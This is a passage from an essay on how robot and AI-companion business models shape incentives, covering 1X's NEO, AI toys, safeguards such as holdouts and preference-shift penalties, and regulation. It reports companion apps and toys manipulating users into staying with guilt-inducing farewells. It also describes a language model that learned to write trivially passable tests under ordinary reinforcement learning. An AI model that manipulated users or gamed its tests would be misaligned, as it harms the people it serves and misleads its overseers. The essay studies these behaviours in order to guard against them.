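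An outright sale is safer in this respect, because the customer pays before the robot can change her. The maker could still profit later if she needs a replacement, but her opinion of the robot probably matters more to a young company. 1X hopes to expand production from 10,000 robots a year to more than 100,000 by the end of 2027, and it will struggle to sell that many if the first owners are unhappy.

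### Income from data and from shopping

Makers have another reason to care how much people use a robot they have already paid for: its use can produce training data. Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder and chief executive, told Freethink that success in AI is "all about the data", and the site describes collecting training data as the main goal of 1X's early home placements. Børnich has also described a "social contract" under which the first customers supply data from their homes so the company can improve NEO.

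This incentive differs from an advertiser's. A model learns little from the thousandth recording of the same towel, so a maker that wants data should want owners to try new chores, and owners often want that too. Expert sessions take up employees' time, so if the price already covers those sessions, 1X has a reason to make them unnecessary. The company may also come to need less home data, since the world model it presented in January draws on a vast number of internet videos.

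A maker could still be tempted to press reluctant owners for consent. When TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about a robot that learns from data in their homes, only 48 of the 870 respondents were happy with the idea, and 340 called it awful and a total breach of privacy. They chose to take part, so the figures don't represent the public. If a similarly small share of owners consented, the shared model would learn mostly from people who are unusually comfortable with robots.

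Payments from shops or brands would bring the robot's incentives closer to a recommender's. The launch announcement mentions no such payments. NEO can already look at the ingredients on a counter and suggest a dish, according to Jang and colleagues, and it keeps the grocery list. If a maker accepted payments from shops or brands, it could earn money when the robot changed what its owner wants to eat.

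Suppose a household spends $600 a month on groceries and the maker takes a 5% commission, or $30. Losing a subscriber would cost the maker more than 16 times that amount each month, so it would have good reason not to annoy subscribers with bad suggestions. Selling the robot outright gives the maker the least reason to foster dependence, because the household pays no monthly fee. But the commission might then be the maker's only regular income from that household, which could give it the most reason to sell recommendations.

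Some toy makers already have ties to advertisers. According to The National (2025), Miko, which makes a small talking robot for children, warns that it may share some data with outside game developers and advertising partners. The warning doesn't show that Miko's robots promote anything or that the company trains them on what children buy.

### Robots that sell company

People who buy a companion robot are paying for the interaction itself. NEO is partly a companion robot, since 1X advertises jokes, stories and games under the heading "Companion" on its *NEO Home Robot* page. Toys that talk through AI models offer mostly conversation.

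Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested three of these toys: Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. Its researchers used accounts set to ages 6 to 13, asked prepared questions and played freely. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the toys are designed to foster attachment, for example by using a child's name and remembering past conversations. The makers describe the toys as educational, but the assessment calls companionship "the actual business model". CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that toys in the tests agreed when told they were a child's best friend, and that one said, "I really look forward to our chats."

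These features are good evidence of what the designers wanted the toys to be like, but weaker evidence about training, because a designer can tell a language model to remember names and act like a friend without rewarding it for anything. The testers were adults, so they could observe how the toys behaved but not how attached children became to them.

How a company charges for conversation also affects whether it gains from more of it. Some AI toys offer constant companionship but limit free use to 30 hours a month, according to Common Sense Media. A child who talks to one for two hours a day reaches that limit in about two weeks. The maker earns nothing from the free hours but gains if the child wants more. Realbotix's planned monthly allowance of conversation could create a similar incentive with adults. Under an unlimited subscription, extra hours would bring the maker no direct revenue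 and would add to the cost of running the language model.

### Making it harder to say goodbye

If a companion's maker earns more from longer conversations, its cheapest way to raise revenue could be to keep users from ending conversations already under way. De Freitas and colleagues studied this in chatbot apps, which offer much the same product as a talking robot but without a body.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a companion app for well-being, 11.5% included a farewell. The figure was 23.2% for the older chatbot Cleverbot, and it rose above half in very long conversations. A farewell is useful to a company that wants to keep people talking, because it shows when a user is about to leave.

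The researchers then audited six widely used companion apps, of which three carried advertising and five sold premium features. They used GPT-4o to simulate users who exchanged four messages with the app and then said goodbye. Of 1,200 farewells, 37% drew a reply that used one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One reply was "You're leaving already?" and another offered to show the user a selfie.

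In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though the baseline was probably small because most people have little more to say by then. People stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect, so a system rewarded for the extra messages would also be rewarded for angry replies.

In the final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would leave the app and speak badly of it, and needy or coercive language had the strongest effect. These were stated intentions, not actual cancellations, but they suggest that whether the tactics are profitable could depend on how the maker charges.

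Suppose a robot's pleading raises monthly cancellations from 5% to 6% of customers. The average customer then stays for 16.7 months instead of 20. A company paid by the minute breaks even if the pleading makes people use the robot 20% more each month. A company charging a flat $499 a month loses about $1,660 per customer, however much they use the robot. A flat subscription therefore discourages tactics that people resent, although it still rewards dependence that they don't mind.

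There is some evidence of the same behaviour in physical products. The US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, reported in 2025 that two of the AI toys it tested sometimes discouraged testers from leaving when they said they had to go. The finding, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), does not include how often this happened. Moneywise reports that three of the toys the group tested had a paid monthly subscription or were due to get one. The chatbot experiments suggest that a subscription alone may not explain such replies, because they could drive customers away.

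### When the buyer is not the user

The threat of cancellation protects users best when they are the ones paying. A child who feels manipulated by a toy can't cancel the subscription. A parent may renew it even if the toy teaches the child nothing, because the child loves the toy and would be upset for days without it. Common Sense Media argues that subscriptions turn children's attachment into a continuing expense for their families.

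Parents can judge a toy without being charmed by it, and most don't want it to be their child's friend. In Common Sense Media's national poll, 70% of parents said it was very or extremely important that an AI toy help their child learn. Only 22% wanted it to be a companion, and 56% specifically did not. A maker that served these parents well would have a reason to reward its robot for helping children learn, as Park and colleagues did with their storytelling robot.

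Parents see little of what they are paying for. Grem and Bondu provide transcripts of conversations, but Miko 3 does not. A third of parents whose children used AI toys didn't know whether the toy had ever said something inappropriate. Some toys send parents assessments of their child's development, which Common Sense Media found were often inaccurate. A maker could improve the results in such a report for less money than it would take to improve the child's vocabulary.

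Care homes could face a similar conflict. A manager might pay for a companion robot because residents call the staff less often when it is with them. Fewer calls could mean that a resident feels less lonely, or that she has stopped asking to be taken outside. The manager can't tell which from the number of calls alone, and the resident may have no say in whether the home renews the contract. If the manager also recorded how often residents went out or saw visitors, the maker would have a better target.

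The owner of a NEO decides for everyone in her household whether 1X may train on data from the home. McGee points out that the robot's cameras also record the other members of the household, including children.

### What a business model can't reveal

How a company earns money indicates what it might want a robot to do, but not what it trained the robot to do. 1X's order page says NEO uses a model called Redwood to learn and repeat chores, but doesn't specify a reward for it. Redwood may not have a reward in the relevant sense, since a robot can learn chores by copying the experts who operate it. In that case, 1X's income would affect the robot mainly through the features its designers add and the version they ship.

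Testing a finished product can show how it behaves without showing why. The companion apps' guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes could come from training on engagement, a designer's instructions, or the human conversations in a language model's training text. On Character.ai, one of the six apps, users create the characters themselves. De Freitas and colleagues show that the apps produce these replies and that they keep people talking, but not that any company trained its app to use them.

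A reassuring test result would be just as hard to interpret. While robots still drop toys and leave towels crooked, those rewarded for finished chores and those rewarded for subscription renewals may behave almost identically, because better housework serves both goals. The difference might appear only once the robots are reliable. Publishing the training reward would help outsiders anticipate it, but they would also need to know how the company chooses which version to ship, because a maker that truthfully says it trains its robots only to complete chores could still ship the version that the fewest customers cancel.

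## Which safeguards from recommenders work for robots

A robot maker can measure how its robots affect people by comparing robots that adapt with robots that don't, even if it keeps its reward function secret. Recommender companies can run this comparison with a holdout, a random group of users who stay on an unadapted algorithm for months. Robot makers could also borrow satisfaction surveys, penalties on changing people's preferences, short planning horizons and outside audits, though each of these depends on something that may be missing in a home.

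### Holdouts in a small fleet

Suppose a robot maker with 10,000 homes and a platform with 100 million users each hold out 1%. For something that about half of people do, such as cooking for themselves in a given week, the smallest change that each company can reliably detect is about

1.4 × √(1/h + 1/a),

where h is the number held out and a is the number on the adaptive version. This is the sample-size formula, adjusted for groups of unequal size. The platform can detect a change of 0.14 percentage points, but the robot maker only one of 14 points. The even split considered earlier brings the robot maker's limit down to about three points, but it keeps half the customers on old software.

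A customer who pays $499 a month for a robot kept on old software would mind that it still drops toys her neighbour's robot has learned to pick up, whereas someone whose feed runs on last year's algorithm may never notice. The maker could instead give every home the same improvements in grasping and safety, and hold back only updates to what the robot says, what it suggests and where it puts things. This would also make the comparison more informative, because better housework could otherwise explain any difference between the groups. It requires software that keeps these functions separate, which a single network that turns camera images directly into movement may not do.

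### One home as its own comparison

A robot that learns from one household has no other homes to serve as a holdout. The nearest substitute is to return the robot to its unadapted policy for a while, as Del Duchetto and Hanheide did for two weeks with the museum guide robot Lindsey. This works in a museum because new visitors keep arriving, and most have presumably never met the adapted robot. At home, the same people live through both periods, so the habits they formed with the adapted robot carry over into the unadapted period.

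Suppose an owner cooks five evenings a week, and her robot alternates weekly between its adapted and unadapted policies. Each adapted week costs her 0.3 evenings of cooking, and 90% of the accumulated loss survives into the next week:

loss this week = 0.9 × last week's loss + 0.3 (in adapted weeks only)

| Week | Policy | Evenings she cooks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adapted | 4.70 |
| 2 | Unadapted | 4.73 |
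| 3 | Adapted | 4.46 |
| 4 | Unadapted | 4.51 |
| 5 | Adapted | 4.26 |
| 6 | Unadapted | 4.33 |
| 7 | Adapted | 4.10 |
| 8 | Unadapted | 4.19 |

The user cooks on an average of 4.38 evenings in adapted weeks and 4.44 in unadapted weeks, so the trial finds a difference of 0.06 evenings a week. But by the end of the trial she is cooking on 0.8 fewer evenings a week than at the start, and if the adapted policy were left on permanently, she would eventually cook on three fewer.

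If a fraction r of the loss survives each week, the gap between the two kinds of week eventually settles at

(1 − r) / (1 + r)

of the full long-run effect. The trial finds the whole effect if nothing carries over, a third of it if half does, and 5% if 90% does. Alternating weeks therefore work well for influence that fades overnight and badly for lasting changes in what people want or can do. Longer periods help. With twelve weeks on each policy, comparing only the last week of each would reveal 56% of the full effect, but a single comparison would take nearly six months.

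Tossing a coin each week to decide whether the robot adapts is better than strict alternation. If a family's children stay every other week, alternating could make the children's effect look like the robot's. Random order also allows a direct test for carry-over, by comparing unadapted weeks that follow an adapted week with those that follow an unadapted one. In the example, the two differ by 0.27 evenings. If the owner's cooking otherwise varies with a standard deviation of one evening, the test needs about 220 weeks of each kind, or 17 years in all, so even this design needs a fleet. Ninety homes could supply the same amount of data in about ten weeks.

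A simpler precaution is to record how often she cooks before the robot starts adapting. The fall from five evenings a week to 4.2 is then visible in both kinds of week. The record can't show whether the robot or a new job caused the fall, but it gives somebody a reason to look into it.

### Asking people what they think later

A survey of considered satisfaction asks people later whether what they watched or read was worth it. A platform can survey a small sample of users and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. A robot maker could do the same across a fleet, but a single home produces very few answers. One survey a month, with six months on each of two policies, would reliably detect only a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations or more.

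The robot is poorly suited to asking its owner for feedback, since she may not want to disappoint a machine that seems fond of her. Sending the questions to her phone avoids some of that pressure, but doesn't help if the robot has already changed her tastes. The owner in the cooking example would sincerely report that she enjoys being served.

The questions a maker asks owners therefore need to cover more than satisfaction. Ashton and Franklin want recommenders to learn people's meta-preferences, such as a wish not to enjoy a certain film. A maker could ask the owner about such wishes before the robot adapts and show her the answers a year later. If she had written that she hoped to cook more, she could judge how she had changed as well as how good the robot's dinners were. She would still be judging by her later preferences, but she would know what she had wanted earlier.

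Ashton and Franklin also suggest that a recommender show users what it has inferred about them. If a user says she doesn't particularly like 1970s musicals, the system can treat her recent viewing as an anomaly. An owner could likewise tell her robot that she doesn't care which mug she uses, which might save it weeks of swapping mugs.

### Penalties on changing people

To apply the shift penalty from Carroll and Dragan's simulation to real people, a robot maker needs interaction histories from many users under varied policies, a rule for how tastes produce choices, and a reference point for measuring the shift.

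A fleet of robots could supply the user histories. The rule for how people choose is harder to get, because a feed offers people a list of options, while a robot usually just does one thing. The robot would have to offer real choices now and then, such as a lesson or a meal, and record both options. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates of users' tastes stayed fairly accurate when they gave the model a somewhat wrong rule. A worse rule also predicted choices less well, so a maker could check its rule against the choices in its own data.

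The simulation used the tastes people would develop under random recommendations as one reference point, but a home robot that moved knives at random would be dangerous. A maker could instead compare against homes where the robot runs the unadapted policy, or against a few weeks of observation before the robot starts work. The second option doesn't account for changes that would have happened anyway, such as a child growing up.

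The size of the penalty is easy to set in the cooking example. Once the owner depends on the robot, its reward is 0.15 a week higher than a teaching robot's, so a weekly penalty above 0.15 for her lost interest removes the long-run gain. But the hip patient whose robot coaxed him through his exercises gave the same ratings as she did, and the same penalty on his new liking for exercise would favour a robot that let him rest. Carroll's team accept that their method will sometimes penalize harmless policies.

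Another result of the simulation that matters for robots is that planning ahead lowered the recommender's score when it pursued engagement alone, but raised it once a penalty made its objective also count the user's other possible tastes. Without the penalty, the short-sighted recommender scored 9.69 on the sum of engagement and the two measures of fit, and the planner scored 6.33. With the penalty, the planner scored 16.05 and the short-sighted recommender 12.90.

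### Why robots need a longer horizon

A short planning horizon is the easiest remedy to apply, since it needs no data about anyone. It does relatively little harm to a recommender's performance, because the next click arrives within seconds. But a robot packing a phone may work for two or three minutes before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. If it makes 30 decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.99, a success one minute away keeps about a seventy-millionth of its weight, and the robot learns almost nothing from it.

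For most chores, the designer can end the horizon when the chore ends, as the published fleet systems do. Jobs that take weeks are harder, because the robot has to look far ahead to do them well. Not watering the plants does no harm today, for example, and exercises after an operation hurt before they help. Over those same weeks, the person the robot is helping may change.

### Planning ahead, except through the owner's attitudes

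Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to keep the long horizon. The designer marks some parts of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. A person's preferences are their main example. The system then chooses the action a that maximizes

U(a, Z under ā).

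U is the total reward and ā is a default action. Z stands for the delicate parts, which the calculation treats as they would be if the system had taken ā. The system gets credit for everything action a achieves except through changes to Z.

In the paper's example, an agent has to fetch an ice cream before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the long route and 10 for the short one, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary learning agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate, the agent evaluates the short route as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent does take the short route. The protection is limited, because the agent also has no incentive to pull the person out. Similarly, a robot built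 this way wouldn't make its owner dependent on it to get more reward, but it also wouldn't try to revive her interest in cooking once she had lost it.

Farquhar and his co-authors describe three ways to estimate Z. The designer can simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy, use a rule for how people normally change, or hold Z at its recorded starting value. With the third method, the owner in the cooking example still wants to cook in every forecast. Dependence then earns 0.6 a week and teaching earns 0.8, so the robot teaches no matter how far ahead it plans. It can still buy ingredients on Monday for a lesson on Thursday.

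The hip patient is a harder case because his rating rises by 0.35 partly from being able to walk and partly from coming to enjoy exercise. Only the enjoyment is an attitude. If walking accounts for 0.25 of the rise, the robot values exercise at 0.85 a week against 0.8 for rest, and keeps coaxing him to exercise. If walking accounts for 0.15, it values exercise at 0.75 and lets him rest. The designer also has to decide whether skills are delicate. If only tastes count as delicate, a robot rewarded for subscription renewals could still gain when its owner forgets how to cook.

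Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the toy news recommender that Krueger's team had built. With all three estimates, users' interests drifted more slowly, accuracy fell only slightly, and training took less than 15% longer. Interests still drifted even when recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. The method removes an incentive to change people but doesn't prevent changes that occur as side effects. A robot that cooks every night only because its dinners are good may still lead its owner to stop cooking. The objective is also hard to estimate. For plans of more than one step, experiments alone can't separate effects that run through the owner's attitudes from other effects, so the robot needs a simulated owner or further assumptions.

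A related method relies on a person for foresight. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system only on the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. A physiotherapist could approve today's exercises because she expects them to help in a month, and the robot would learn to propose them without ever learning from next month's ratings. The overseer must judge from a forecast because, when approval depended on actual outcomes, the system could again learn harmful strategies that spanned several steps.

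In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. However, a system trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognize, and it can still flatter the overseer within a single step. In early 2025, MONA's developers didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited. In a home, the most convenient overseer would be the owner, who is also the person the robot has the most opportunity to charm.

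### Auditing a robot from outside

Home robots have no equivalent of the browser extension that Milli's team used to audit Twitter. Owners could donate transcripts if the maker provides them, but transcripts omit the robot's gestures and the position of objects such as biscuits, and video would compromise the privacy of everyone in the home.

Auditors could also test robots with invented owners, as De Freitas and his colleagues tested companion apps with simulated users. If auditors could edit the profile in the robot's memory, they could hold the same conversation as a lonely widower and then as a busy parent. Detecting targeting this way would cost much less than sampling real homes, provided that the auditors thought of the right traits. These may be hard to guess, since the trait in one variant of the experiment by Williams and colleagues was a favourite colour.

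A robot is also harder to audit because several companies may control it. 陈, 原 and 李 (2026), in *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）*, a compliance guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describe products whose body, sensors, language model and cloud servers come from different suppliers. They advise companies to establish who chooses the model, who sets the robot's permissions, who can update or stop it remotely, and who holds the records needed to reconstruct what it did. They also warn that a model update or a customer's settings can undo safeguards a company has already tested. Auditors therefore have to state which software version they examined, and somebody has to repeat the important tests after an update.

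### Putting the room back and asking first

Robots also allow some safeguards that feeds don't, because a home has an arrangement that its owner made before the robot arrived, and a feed has no such earlier arrangement to restore. A robot could record where everything stands on its first day and then log each object it moves. An owner who says "put the kitchen back" would then get her own layout again.

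Such a record would help the robot tell its own tidying from the owner's taste. It would also make the swap test easier to interpret, since restoring the old layout removes the direct effect of placement and leaves only the habit. But the old layout may no longer suit someone who now uses a wheelchair. The record is also a detailed map of a private home, so the safest place to keep it is on the robot, where the owner can delete it.

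The other safeguard is asking permission. Ashton and Franklin propose that a system that can predict how a recommendation would change someone's preferences should ask that person before making it, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. A feed makes too many choices to ask about each one, but a robot makes few lasting changes in a week, such as moving a sofa or no longer buying a food, and could ask about all of them.

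The earlier rule for questions was to ask when the cost of interrupting, c, is below 1 − p, where p is the robot's confidence in its guess. If a wrong guess would go uncorrected for n days, at a cost of 1 each day, the rule becomes

c < n(1 − p).

At 95% confidence, the limit rises from 0.05 for one day's towels to 1.5 for a change that would last 30 days, so the robot should ask even when it is nearly sure.

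Some lasting changes are hard to notice when they begin. An owner may gradually stop cooking as the robot makes her dinners, so the robot would need a trigger for checking with her, such as asking after ten dinners in a row whether she wants it to continue. A robot rewarded for being useful might also word the question to get a yes, or repeat it until she gives in. Fixed wording and a limit on repeats would help.

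### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

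The Act covers robots because its definition of an AI system includes systems whose outputs influence physical environments. The ban applies to a technique's effects as well as its objective, so it may cover tactics that nobody intended. A maker could still argue that a tactic found by training was not "purposefully" manipulative. The ban fits a robot that frightens an old man out of cancelling his subscription much better than one whose owner gradually stops cooking, because in the second case it is hard to identify an impaired decision or a significant harm.

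China's Interim Measures on human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, come closer to regulating what a maker optimizes. シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full Japanese translation. Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Article 8 prohibits pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, including by voice, and forbids it to obstruct the user's exit by prolonging the conversation. A companion robot that pleaded to be left on would probably break that rule.

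The Measures also require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, which makes more sense for an app than for a robot that is in the house all day. Providers must assess safety when they launch a service, and again if it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers hours of use, users' ages, complaints and the handling of emergencies, but it doesn't list changes in what users want. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, less than the price of two NEOs, though regulators can also order a provider to shut the service down.

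Whether China's Measures cover a robot depends mainly on whether it offers continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists AI companions and virtual relationships as examples of their targets. A robot that only folds towels is not covered. A talking companion appears to be, since the text covers interaction by voice and "other forms" and makes no exception for robots. However, the December 2025 draft from China's internet regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), applied to "products or services", while the final version mentions only services. A company that sells the hardware but gets the conversation service from another provider may therefore have some room to deny responsibility. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the Measures for being unclear about whom they regulate and propose separate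 duties for direct and indirect providers.

A separate 2026 system of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI covers physical safety and liability, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026). The Measures contain nothing specific about a robot that influences people by moving their food or furniture.

California's SB 243 regulates "companion chatbots". The enacted text, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, defines these as AI systems with a natural-language interface that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The definition doesn't require a screen, so a talking toy or one of Realbotix's torsos seems to qualify, but it excludes robots that can't hold a conversation.

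Whether SB 243 applies to NEO is less certain. NEO converses and remembers, which suggests that it does, but the law exempts some stand-alone voice assistants. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a device is exempt only if it neither sustains a relationship nor produces responses likely to stir emotions. Another firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, reads the exemption as covering "home management devices", and a maker of housework robots might use that reading to claim it. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects disputes over when repeated conversations become a sustained relationship.

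Companies covered by SB 243 must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a person, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither duty limits what a company may reward its robot for. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill lost some supporters because amendments exempted smart speakers and replaced third-party audits with self-reporting.
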